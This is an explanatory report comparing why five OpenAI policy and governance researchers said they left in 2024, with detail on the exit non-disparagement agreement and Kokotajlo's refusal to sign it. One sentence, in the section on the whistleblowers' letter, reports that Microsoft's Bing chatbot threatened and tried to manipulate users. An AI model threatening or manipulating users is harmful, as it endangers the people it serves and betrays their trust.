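# Why OpenAI's governance staff said they left in 2024: the stated reasons compared

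## Who left, and what they were free to say

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. It later added a profit-making arm under the non-profit's control and took $13 billion from Microsoft. In February 2024 a deal that let employees sell some of their stakes valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

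During 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people it had hired to think about what AGI might do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August. Some gave no reason for leaving, but Kokotajlo and four others who had worked on policy and governance, Gretchen Krueger, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell, explained their decisions publicly. Their reasons ranged from lost trust in the company to a wish to do other work, and should be weighed against what each of them could safely say. Until late May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them that their stake in the company depended on the promise.

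### The work of the governance staff

Brundage ran much of this work and gives the best account of it in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024). He credits the two teams he led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with shaping how OpenAI released its models. The teams started its external red teaming programme, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and what OpenAI has done to reduce them. Their published research covered the social effects of language models, AI agents, the regulation of the most advanced systems, and compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling the chips it needs.

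By 2024 Brundage was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising OpenAI's executives and board. He divided the subject into whether OpenAI itself could look after increasingly powerful systems and whether the rest of the world could manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. He had also helped write several versions of the company's policy on publication review, which research must pass before staff may publish it.

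Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service through which outside developers use the company's models. She then moved to Policy Research, where her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. She led a team there called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Ngo researched AI governance and reported to Brundage. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting how soon advanced AI might arrive and in what way.

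Technical safety work was different from governance work. The best-known group doing it at OpenAI was the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led and which looked for ways to control systems smarter than humans. Leike's list of his group's achievements included an early language model trained on human feedback, methods for supervising models whose work people cannot easily check, and automated tools for seeing what goes on inside a neural network. Such research depends on experiments that need computing power. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team. Tech Brew, in an April 2026 summary of reporting by the New Yorker, said the team received around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

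A policy researcher needs far less hardware than an alignment researcher, but does need decision-makers to listen and permission to publish. The two could therefore both be unhappy at OpenAI in the same year for different reasons. The press mostly ignored the distinction. Fortune introduced Brundage as a long-serving AI safety researcher, and Transformer reported the departure of Ngo, a governance researcher, under the headline *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. The two kinds of work also overlapped inside the company, since testing for dangerous capabilities is technical work no matter who commissions it.

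### The board crisis of November 2023

All five left after the board crisis of November 2023. That month OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid with the board". Employees protested at once, and the directors did not explain further. According to Vox, Altman arranged a deal that would in effect have moved the company and most of its staff to Microsoft. Within five days he had his job back, and much of the board then resigned. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had taken part in the firing, but he publicly regretted it and backed Altman's return. Lawfare noted that the directors who lost their seats were the ones focused on safety, and that they had doubted whether Altman would share safety-related information candidly. An independent investigation followed but, according to Tech Brew, produced no written report,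 so staff had no official findings on why the board had acted.

### Five departures and the cases near them

| Name | Role and time at OpenAI | Left | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, from 2022 | April 2024, by the 18th | Profile on the internet forum LessWrong, April 2024 |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | By 22 May 2024 | Thread on X, 22 May 2024 |
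| Miles Brundage | Head of Policy Research, then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness; over six years | 25 October 2024 | Essay on Substack, 23 October 2024 |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher, from 2021 | Announced 13 November 2024 | Message to colleagues, public the same day |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, from mid-2021 | Late November 2024 | Slack message to colleagues, which she then posted on Substack |

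This comparison covers people who worked on governance or policy at OpenAI, left in 2024 and publicly explained why. Several well-known departures do not meet all three criteria.

Leike is not among the five because he held a technical post, as OpenAI's head of alignment, and largely described a technical team's struggle for computing power. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a long thread on X, where he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Krueger, who is one of the five, said when she announced her own exit that she shared his concerns and had others, Gizmodo reported.

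William Saunders also belonged to Superalignment. He resigned on 15 February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a third member of the team, on 11 April for allegedly leaking confidential information, so his account describes a dismissal, not a decision to leave. Cullen O'Keefe comes closest to fitting this comparison, because Lawfare counted him, with Kokotajlo, as a member of the governance team. He also left in this period, for the Institute for Law & AI, but did not give the kind of public explanation that the five did.

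Steven Adler is a borderline case. He left late in 2024 after four years and said nothing in public until 27 January 2025, when he posted on X that a race towards AGI was "a very risky gamble". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) describes him as a safety lead who ran research and programmes for both product launches and more speculative long-term systems. Much of that work is close to what Brundage's teams did, and a looser rule would include him. This report excludes him because he made his statement in 2025 and had a safety title and, to a lesser degree, because the statement is mostly about the pressure that rival laboratories put on one another and only a little about OpenAI.

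### How the exit agreement worked

The arrangement that kept former staff quiet began when they were hired. OpenAI paid employees partly in salary and partly in Profit Participation Units, which gave the holder a share in the company's value and which everyone involved treated as equity. Many employees received more of their pay in units than in cash. A unit "vested" once the employee had worked long enough to earn it. Because OpenAI was private, holders couldn't sell vested units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI hosted.

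The papers for these units included a clause headed "Release of Claims", which Mowshowitz reproduces. It gave a departing employee sixty days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company. If the employee did not sign, the units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". The clause affected vested units, because unvested ones went back to OpenAI anyway when someone left. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who uncovered the scheme, explained that so few people had noticed because a general release, in ordinary legal use, is a waiver in which the two sides agree not to sue each other over what has already happened. Even a careful reader would have expected to sign something of that kind, and nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought.

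The agreement that departing employees received contained more than a waiver. It committed them to settle disputes by arbitration and not to poach OpenAI's staff. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company, had no end date, and covered criticism drawn entirely from public information. On Piper's reading, a former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor might already be in breach. Another clause required employees to keep the agreement itself secret and its terms confidential "now and forever". Anyone who breached these terms was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no stated ceiling.

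Another clause, whose scope is disputed, forbade employees "to interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with its staff, suppliers and investors. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) interpreted this as banning almost anything that might harm the business, which would have caused problems for a former employee who proposed regulation. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of the agreements, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. The post was not written by lawyers, and a note added to it concedes that he might be right.

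Secrecy did as much as money to make the arrangement effective. People who had signed could not disclose that they had, so outsiders could easily assume that hundreds of silent former employees had no criticisms.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. The original clause allowed sixty days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two weeks, and a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California lawyer and one of four employment law specialists Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

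Most people signed. After one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would keep units worth a great deal on paper but be unable to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a sale, and allowed it to reduce the vested holding of anyone it dismissed to zero.

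Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and now heads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote under the LessWrong post that later legal advice had persuaded her it was unlikely to be enforceable. When she signed, she had assumed that it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She thought she was probably influenced by a wish to be known as someone who keeps to what she has signed, so that AI companies would continue to trust her with confidential information. Her account suggests that money was not the only reason people stayed silent. But she had sold her units the year before the story broke, and her experience may differ from that of a colleague with most of a family's savings tied up in them.

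### Disclosure and release

The scheme came to light the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the lifelong ban on criticism, the ban on acknowledging the agreement and the threat to vested equity. Kokotajlo, the one former employee she could name, had refused to sign and had said publicly that he expected to lose a very large sum as a result. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy, and when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

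Altman responded on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, and said the provision should never have been there. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had spotted it about a month earlier.

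Piper's second article, on 22 May, drew on company documents that made those apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that told the recipient, in plain language, to sign a release within sixty days in order to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the holding company's founding documents. His signature does not prove that he read every clause. Kwon's case is more awkward for the company, because the demand was the point of the letter he signed. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted what Altman had said.

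Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the same Wednesday. That day OpenAI also announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On Thursday 23 May it wrote to former employees to say that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees. Piper welcomed the change but noted that the company had not yet promised to stop shutting critics out of share sales.

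For some weeks outsiders could not tell how many people the release had reached. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release when the post appeared. It asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, so that anyone still silent would stand out. The release letters also varied. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement as a whole. In others, including those sent to Barnes and to a person who had worked there in 2017, it lifted only the bans on criticism and on poaching staff. Barnes pointed out that under the original terms both sides had to sign any change, which left the legal standing of an email unclear. The employee from 2017 was now free to criticise the company but apparently still had a duty not to mention that he had ever promised not to, and he wrote to the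 personnel department for permission before saying anything.

Piper answered the doubters in the discussion under the post. She said that about half a dozen former employees she had known before the release had all since told her they were free, and that many others had confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the letter, except people with mutual clauses, including Sutskever. No one else can check these private conversations. Still, she had better contacts among former staff than any other outsider and had shown no inclination to spare the company. OpenAI would also have been taking a strange risk if it had announced a release and then secretly withheld it from the people most likely to complain.

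### What the five could say

Kokotajlo was the only one of the five to speak before OpenAI agreed to release former employees from the non-disparagement agreement. He could do so because he had not signed it. Krueger posted her thread on 22 May, the day the second Vox article appeared and the company announced the release, and a day before the release letters went out. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* lists her among the former employees who were never under the agreement, either because they refused it or because OpenAI never offered it, so she did not need a letter.

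Brundage, Ngo and Campbell left five to six months later, when OpenAI should already have removed the clause from its standard papers. If OpenAI kept its word, none of the five was bound by a promise not to criticise the company when they gave their reasons. In that case, the contract that Piper exposed does not explain the friendlier tone of the autumn statements.

A separate duty of confidentiality outlasted the release. OpenAI's staff sign non-disclosure agreements when they join, as employees of technology companies generally do, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit papers did not cancel his. The Decoder reported in May 2024 that he was still not allowed to say everything for this reason. Barnes thought such agreements mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. She argued that they already prohibit any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the clause adds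 a restriction only on criticism based on public facts. In practice, a former employee could say she had lost trust in the leadership but could not describe the meeting or memo that made her lose it. The same limit still applied in June 2024, when current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter about risk and secrecy. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed what their agreements kept them from adding.

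Barnes named two other pressures, neither of which comes from a contract. AI companies can informally make life harder for a critic, for instance by losing interest in joint research or by mistreating the critic's friends and collaborators who still work there. Many researchers also want a reputation as neutral experts, and publicly attacking a former employer would put that at risk. Both pressures are stronger for someone who plans to keep working in AI policy, as Brundage and Ngo said they did.

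The autumn statements also came from people who had not quite left. Brundage published his essay two days before his last day, while he was handing over projects to a colleague and still hoping to publish a paper jointly with OpenAI. Ngo and Campbell wrote farewells to their colleagues, Campbell a few weeks after the company had broken up the AGI Readiness team.

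## Daniel Kokotajlo: lost confidence in the company

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 without publishing an essay or open letter. He wrote on his LessWrong profile that he had quit the company after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Gizmodo and Piper quoted the line in May, after better-known colleagues had begun to leave.

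Kokotajlo wrote that he no longer expected OpenAI to behave responsibly when it had built AI systems smarter than people or was about to. This was a forecast, not an accusation that OpenAI had already behaved irresponsibly. Nobody could check it in 2024, and OpenAI's record with ChatGPT was at most indirect evidence, because the decisions that worried him had not come up yet.

He did not define "responsibly", and he named no event, decision or person. "It" refers to the company, but OpenAI's leaders would decide how the company behaved around the time of AGI, so the sentence is in effect a judgement on them. His stated reason is purely a push reason, meaning that it concerns something wrong at the company, and he mentioned no better job or project elsewhere.

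Kokotajlo might have written so little because the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still applied, but that is probably not the only reason. Within weeks he told other LessWrong users that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say about the company.

### How the explanation grew

In May, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, he told Vox that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but that it "slowly became clear to many of us" that this would not happen (quoted in the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*). He said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

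Kokotajlo now refers explicitly to the leaders and to colleagues who had reached the same conclusion. He also describes changing his mind slowly, with no single cause. The word "ability" changes the charge slightly, because well-meaning leaders can still be incapable of a task. His June comments were more about what OpenAI was willing to do.

On 4 June Kokotajlo posted a thread on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz printed in full in *OpenAI #8*. In it Kokotajlo said for the first time that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He wrote that people started resigning when they realised this, and that he was neither the first nor the last.

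An outsider could in principle test that claim by measuring the company's spending on research. In mid-2023, OpenAI announced something like a pivot when it pledged computing power to the Superalignment team. If the team received as little of it as the New Yorker later reported, the pledge probably supports Kokotajlo's account, and at least doesn't count against it.

The New York Times published an interview with him the same day, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2023 he had become so worried that he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks, even at the expense of improving its models. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. This is only one side of a private conversation, and the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to the newspaper did not address it. If his account is accurate, it helps explain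 why he spoke of lost trust and not just a disagreement over priorities, since agreement followed by little change would have given him more reason to doubt what the leadership told him than open opposition would.

He also told the newspaper that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He cited a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India as an example of the board's weakness, but Microsoft disputed his account.

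His farewell email is the most useful evidence of his reason in the interview. He wrote it in April, before journalists took an interest in him, so he is unlikely to have worked up the complaint for the press. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, adding that he was concerned "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". The email closely matches the profile line and adds the claims that OpenAI was moving too fast and that its staff were talking themselves into it, but it names no incident. He was harsher with the newspaper, describing the company as "recklessly racing" to be first.

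In August 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to publish a safety and security protocol and protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state's Attorney General. OpenAI opposed it. On 22 August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) listed the incidents in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which they wrote to urge Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers to pass the bill. They said they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems".

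The joint version adds "honestly" and drops the reference to AGI from the sentence. Kokotajlo's original complaint was about what OpenAI would do at a critical moment in the future. The joint version covers how it was already developing its systems, and the evidence that follows is all about the past. The letter starts with the exit agreement. It then says that GPT-4 was released early in India, in violation of internal safety procedures, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and tried to manipulate them. It also says that OpenAI claimed strict security despite a major breach, and dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Finally, it mentions the departures of prominent safety researchers and quotes Leike's criticisms.

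The letter lists these events as grounds for saying that OpenAI "has not given the public reason for confidence", not as Kokotajlo's reasons for resigning. Not all of them were, since Leike did not resign until May and Kokotajlo dealt with the exit agreement only because he was already leaving. The Bing episode, the security breach and the dismissal could have influenced him, but he did not say how much. The letter also represents Saunders, who left two months earlier and had worked on a technical team, so its wording had to suit both men.

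Saunders and Kokotajlo linked these incidents to their forecast by arguing that the incidents caused no catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, and that the companies had no safety processes capable of handling one. By this reasoning, a company that bypasses its own procedures when little is at stake will probably do so when the pressure is greater. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies sometimes tighten their procedures as their products become more dangerous. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping it would do this.

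Much of the letter is about whether OpenAI meant what it had said on regulation. Altman had testified to Congress in favor of government intervention, but the company was now fighting a bill whose requirements, by the signatories' account, it had largely accepted in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments. They dismissed the warning that AI developers would leave California, because the bill would cover anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They saw no prospect of Congress acting in time. They also pointed to Anthropic, a rival AI company, which had asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

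OpenAI's lobbying in August cannot have caused a resignation in April, but Kokotajlo evidently saw it as confirming his doubts about the company, since the two men wrote in their letter that they were "disappointed but not surprised". How far it confirms those doubts depends on the merits of the bill. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, noted that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the fear of AI destroying humanity was overblown and expected it to lead to laws that stifled innovation. Someone who agreed with them could regard opposing SB 1047 as responsible.

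Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition bothered him so much because it was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan "that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, OpenAI and other companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and commit voluntarily to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. Kokotajlo had spent two years on the early stages of such a plan, so he had reason to feel misled when OpenAI resisted the last stage, legislation.

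In the interview, Kokotajlo also said that his concerns about the company's culture began before the board crisis of November 2023, and that he had already started to consider leaving. The removal of directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Afterwards he felt as though Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power", although he acknowledged that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more influence over what they could publish. He didn't regret joining, and thought he had probably made a positive difference, but he wished he had left sooner.

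None of these versions contradicts an earlier one. The "gradual" loss of trust he described in May is consistent with a crisis that settled the matter, if his doubts came first, as he says they did. But his complaint widened between April and August, from what OpenAI would do when it reached AGI to how it was already run. The April email is good evidence that he had the central worry from the start. I found no comparable evidence from the time for the details he added later, such as the pressure on publishing, and he may have given some of them more weight in hindsight.

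Kokotajlo's distrust also had a limit that the profile line did not mention. He and Saunders closed their letter by hoping that, with appropriate regulation, OpenAI "may yet live up to its mission". By August, at least, he had lost confidence specifically in OpenAI's willingness to police itself.

### The refusal to sign

Kokotajlo wrote in his June thread that the exit paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear he would lose his vested equity if he refused to sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided his freedom to speak up later mattered more. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted his decision, and they parted ways.

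The size of Kokotajlo's sacrifice became public through a LessWrong discussion. A user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reward him for refusing, and another user, who was thinking of raising money for him, asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said the family was doing fine and nobody should worry about them. The units had no public market, so estimates of their value varied. In June the New York Times reported Kokotajlo's own estimate of roughly $1.7 million, and in September TIME put the figure at about $2 million.

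In that discussion, he said he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", but was not sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He had turned down most of his family's wealth to keep that ability, and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He gave OpenAI a compatible but different reason, that the policy was unethical. A person could object to the clause on principle without having any criticism to make.

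He may not have lost the money. In his public apology on 18 May, Altman offered to help former employees who had signed one of the old agreements. Another LessWrong user noticed that this left out Kokotajlo, who had not signed. But NBC Los Angeles reported that the letter OpenAI sent to former staff on 23 May also covered people who had not signed, so under its terms he kept his units. simeon_c later wrote under the post that OpenAI had given the units back because of Piper's reporting, but Kokotajlo did not confirm this there. He would still have needed a place in one of OpenAI's share sales to turn the units into money.

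### What the sacrifice is evidence of

Some people took Kokotajlo's refusal as proof that he could be believed. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that donors should cover half of whatever a whistleblower loses, and argued that being willing to give up the other half would be "a costly signal of integrity". This follows a familiar argument in economics that a claim is more credible if making it requires a sacrifice that only someone who meant it would accept. Few former employees would give up most of their savings for the right to criticise an employer they had no serious complaint about.

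Kokotajlo seems to have expected to lose all his units when he refused to sign. He refused before Vox exposed the agreements, before OpenAI backed down and before simeon_c proposed compensating him. He probably kept the units, but that does not affect the argument, which depends on the loss he expected when he decided.

Kokotajlo could have had other motives for refusing to sign, though nothing he wrote suggests that he was counting on a reward or a legal victory. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy. Kokotajlo went on to found and lead the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI, and his refusal can only have helped his standing among people who follow such work. But his nervousness about the press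 makes a bid for fame unlikely. Another participant doubted that OpenAI's threat would hold up in court, and an employee who shared that doubt would have expected to lose less by refusing.

OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity for refusing to sign the agreement, not for resigning. He could have left for exactly the reason on his profile, signed, and kept his units without any risk. His refusal is direct evidence that he valued being free to speak. It supports his stated reason only indirectly, because someone who has lost confidence in a company has an obvious use for that freedom. Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, which cost him nearly a million dollars in equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of Aschenbrenner's own account. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, so his refusal is not evidence of why he left.

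Kokotajlo could have been completely sincere and still wrong about OpenAI. People make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and the size of his sacrifice is not evidence of whether Altman would delay a dangerous model. The weight his judgment deserves depends on what he knew. He was well placed to see whether safety research was growing and whether colleagues could publish work on risk, and he had spoken to Altman directly. He was less able to judge the leaders' intentions, and he was passing on what others had told him about the India test. *AI and integrity* suggested an annual prize for integrity of perhaps $100,000, but recommended that investigators check Kokotajlo's story first if he were considered for it. It also recommended that the judges be at least 90% confident that they would still stand by the award in ten years.

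The argument also does not make other people's reasons less credible. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell left after OpenAI had dropped the threat to vested equity, so they could not have made the same sacrifice.

### His forecast of AGI

Kokotajlo's reason for leaving depends on how soon he expected AGI to arrive. In his previous job, at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted that it might come in 2050. He shortened the estimate after seeing how quickly AI was improving, and in June 2024 he told the New York Times that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. He put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

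With AGI perhaps three years away, Altman and his colleagues were likely to be the ones making decisions about it, and OpenAI had little time to become the company Kokotajlo had hoped for. If AGI had been 25 years away, the character of OpenAI's leadership in 2024 would have mattered much less, because different people would probably have been in charge by then, under different laws. In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle what that involved.

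Short timelines can also be a reason to stay, because someone inside the company might influence the decisions that matter most. Kokotajlo had already tried to persuade Altman with little result, which may be why he found that argument unconvincing.

Ng, Li and LeCun, by contrast, held that AGI was decades away. Kokotajlo answered this kind of objection in his June thread. "Reasonable minds can disagree about whether AGI will happen soon," he wrote, but it seemed foolish to put so few resources into preparing. Even a modest chance of early AGI makes this a good criticism of OpenAI's spending, but it is a weaker explanation of why he had to leave in 2024, since a company with decades to spare could still change course.

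He has revised his dates several times since. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at everything around the end of 2027. He later told Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next. By November 2025 his median estimate for AGI had moved into the 2030s, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported the longer timeline in January 2026, but he and his colleagues shortened their forecasts again in April.

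## Gretchen Krueger: accountability and transparency

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who reported to Miles Brundage, gave notice on 14 May 2024, about a month after Kokotajlo left. She announced it eight days later in a thread on X. She listed things that already needed fixing, including record-keeping and the enforcement of rules, whereas Kokotajlo had predicted how OpenAI would behave when it came close to AGI.

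### The thread of 22 May

In her first post, which CIO News reproduced in *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*, Krueger praised her teammates and thanked Brundage for "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime". She wrote that she felt the stakes of the work she was leaving and that the decision had not been easy.

In posts quoted in Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), Krueger said she had decided to leave independently of Sutskever and Leike, who resigned on the same Tuesday. She had given notice "a few hours before hearing the news" about them. "I share their concerns," she added. "I also have additional and overlapping concerns."

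"We need to do more to improve foundational things," Krueger wrote. She listed accountability, transparency, documentation, policy enforcement and decision-making processes, as well as "the care with which we use our own technology" and mitigations for AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She said these concerns mattered to people and communities and could influence how the future "can be charted, and by whom", and that they should not be misread as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". In another post she warned that technology companies can weaken the people trying to hold them accountable by dividing them.

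Krueger had good reason to stress that she decided independently, since three resignations in a day could easily be mistaken for a walkout. Sutskever's resignation finally prompted Leike's, according to a Bloomberg report that Zvi Mowshowitz cites. If Krueger didn't know about either when she resigned, her resignation is separate evidence that something was wrong. Outsiders can't confirm the order of events, but Brundage would have known when she gave notice, and it would have been foolish to lie about it.

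Krueger decided to leave independently, but her explanation may not have been independent. By 22 May, Leike had published his reasons and Vox had exposed the exit agreements, and either could have affected what she chose to emphasise. Kokotajlo's farewell email does not have this problem.

She also left readers to connect her concerns to her resignation. She announced that she had resigned and then described her concerns, whereas Kokotajlo wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. It is natural to read her concerns as push reasons, but she did not say which mattered most or whether any one of them would have been enough to make her leave.

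### What she wanted improved

Krueger did not define the items on her list, but most have a fairly plain meaning inside an AI company. Decision-making processes determine who judges whether a model is ready for release, what evidence they need and who can stop them. Accountability requires an identifiable person to answer for the result. The exit agreements are a good example of what happens without it. Senior executives had signed the papers, and the chief executive said he had not known what the company was doing.

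A transparent company tells its staff and the public what it has done and why. OpenAI's staff had recently seen the opposite when the investigation into Altman's firing ended without a written report. Documentation is the record that supports such disclosures, including how a company trained and tested a model, what problems it found and why it went ahead anyway. System cards contain some of this information, so Krueger was probably asking OpenAI to expand work that Brundage and her other colleagues had started.

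Policy enforcement could refer to OpenAI's rules for its customers, which forbid certain uses of its models, or to its rules for itself. Care in using "our own technology" is also ambiguous and could cover the products OpenAI builds on its models and the ways its employees use them at work.

OpenAI was in a dispute that week that touched on both items, although Krueger did not mention it. Many listeners thought that Sky, a voice OpenAI had created for ChatGPT, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, whom Altman had twice asked to lend her voice. Executives called the resemblance a coincidence but withdrew Sky. Mowshowitz (2024) says in *OpenAI fallout* that OpenAI had a policy of checking whether its voices sounded like major celebrities. If so, the company either did not apply the policy or applied it badly.

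In the last item, Krueger asked OpenAI for "mitigations", meaning steps to reduce AI's effects outside the company. AI can increase inequality if some people lose work while others collect the gains. It can affect rights through the personal data in a model's training material, or through biased decisions about jobs and loans. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water. Reducing these effects goes further than the research on social impacts that her team already published.

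Neither "safety" nor "AGI" appears in Krueger's list, although Business Insider reported in its headline that she quit over safety. Most of the items would apply equally to a bank or a hospital, which makes them hard to dispute. They are also hard to test, because Krueger did not say how much documentation would be enough or which decision had gone wrong. Her duty of confidentiality may explain why she gave no examples, but not why she set no standard for OpenAI to meet.

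### What Leike and Sutskever said

Leike at first posted only the words "I resigned". He gave his reasons on Friday 17 May, three days after Krueger gave notice and five days before her thread. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. But he had disagreed with its leadership about "the company's core priorities" for quite some time, and they had reached "a breaking point".

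Leike complained mainly about a lack of resources. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its capacity preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed neglected subjects including security, monitoring, alignment and "societal impact". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the computing power it had promised. Leike also criticized the company as a whole, writing that its safety culture and procedures had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".

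He ended by appealing to the employees who remained. He wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company" and that he believed they could make the cultural change needed. He blamed "leadership" without naming Altman.

Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman then published a longer answer that defended OpenAI's work on releasing GPT-4 safely and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for assessing dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that they answered the charge of rushing products out by saying they did not yet know when they would reach "our safety bar for releases" and that delays would be acceptable. They did not address the complaint about computing power.

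Sutskever's farewell differs sharply from the other departure statements. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed its leaders by name, starting with Altman, and said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, concluded that Sutskever seemed to be saying he had not left over safety. His stated reason is, on its face, a pull reason, and it includes no criticism of OpenAI.

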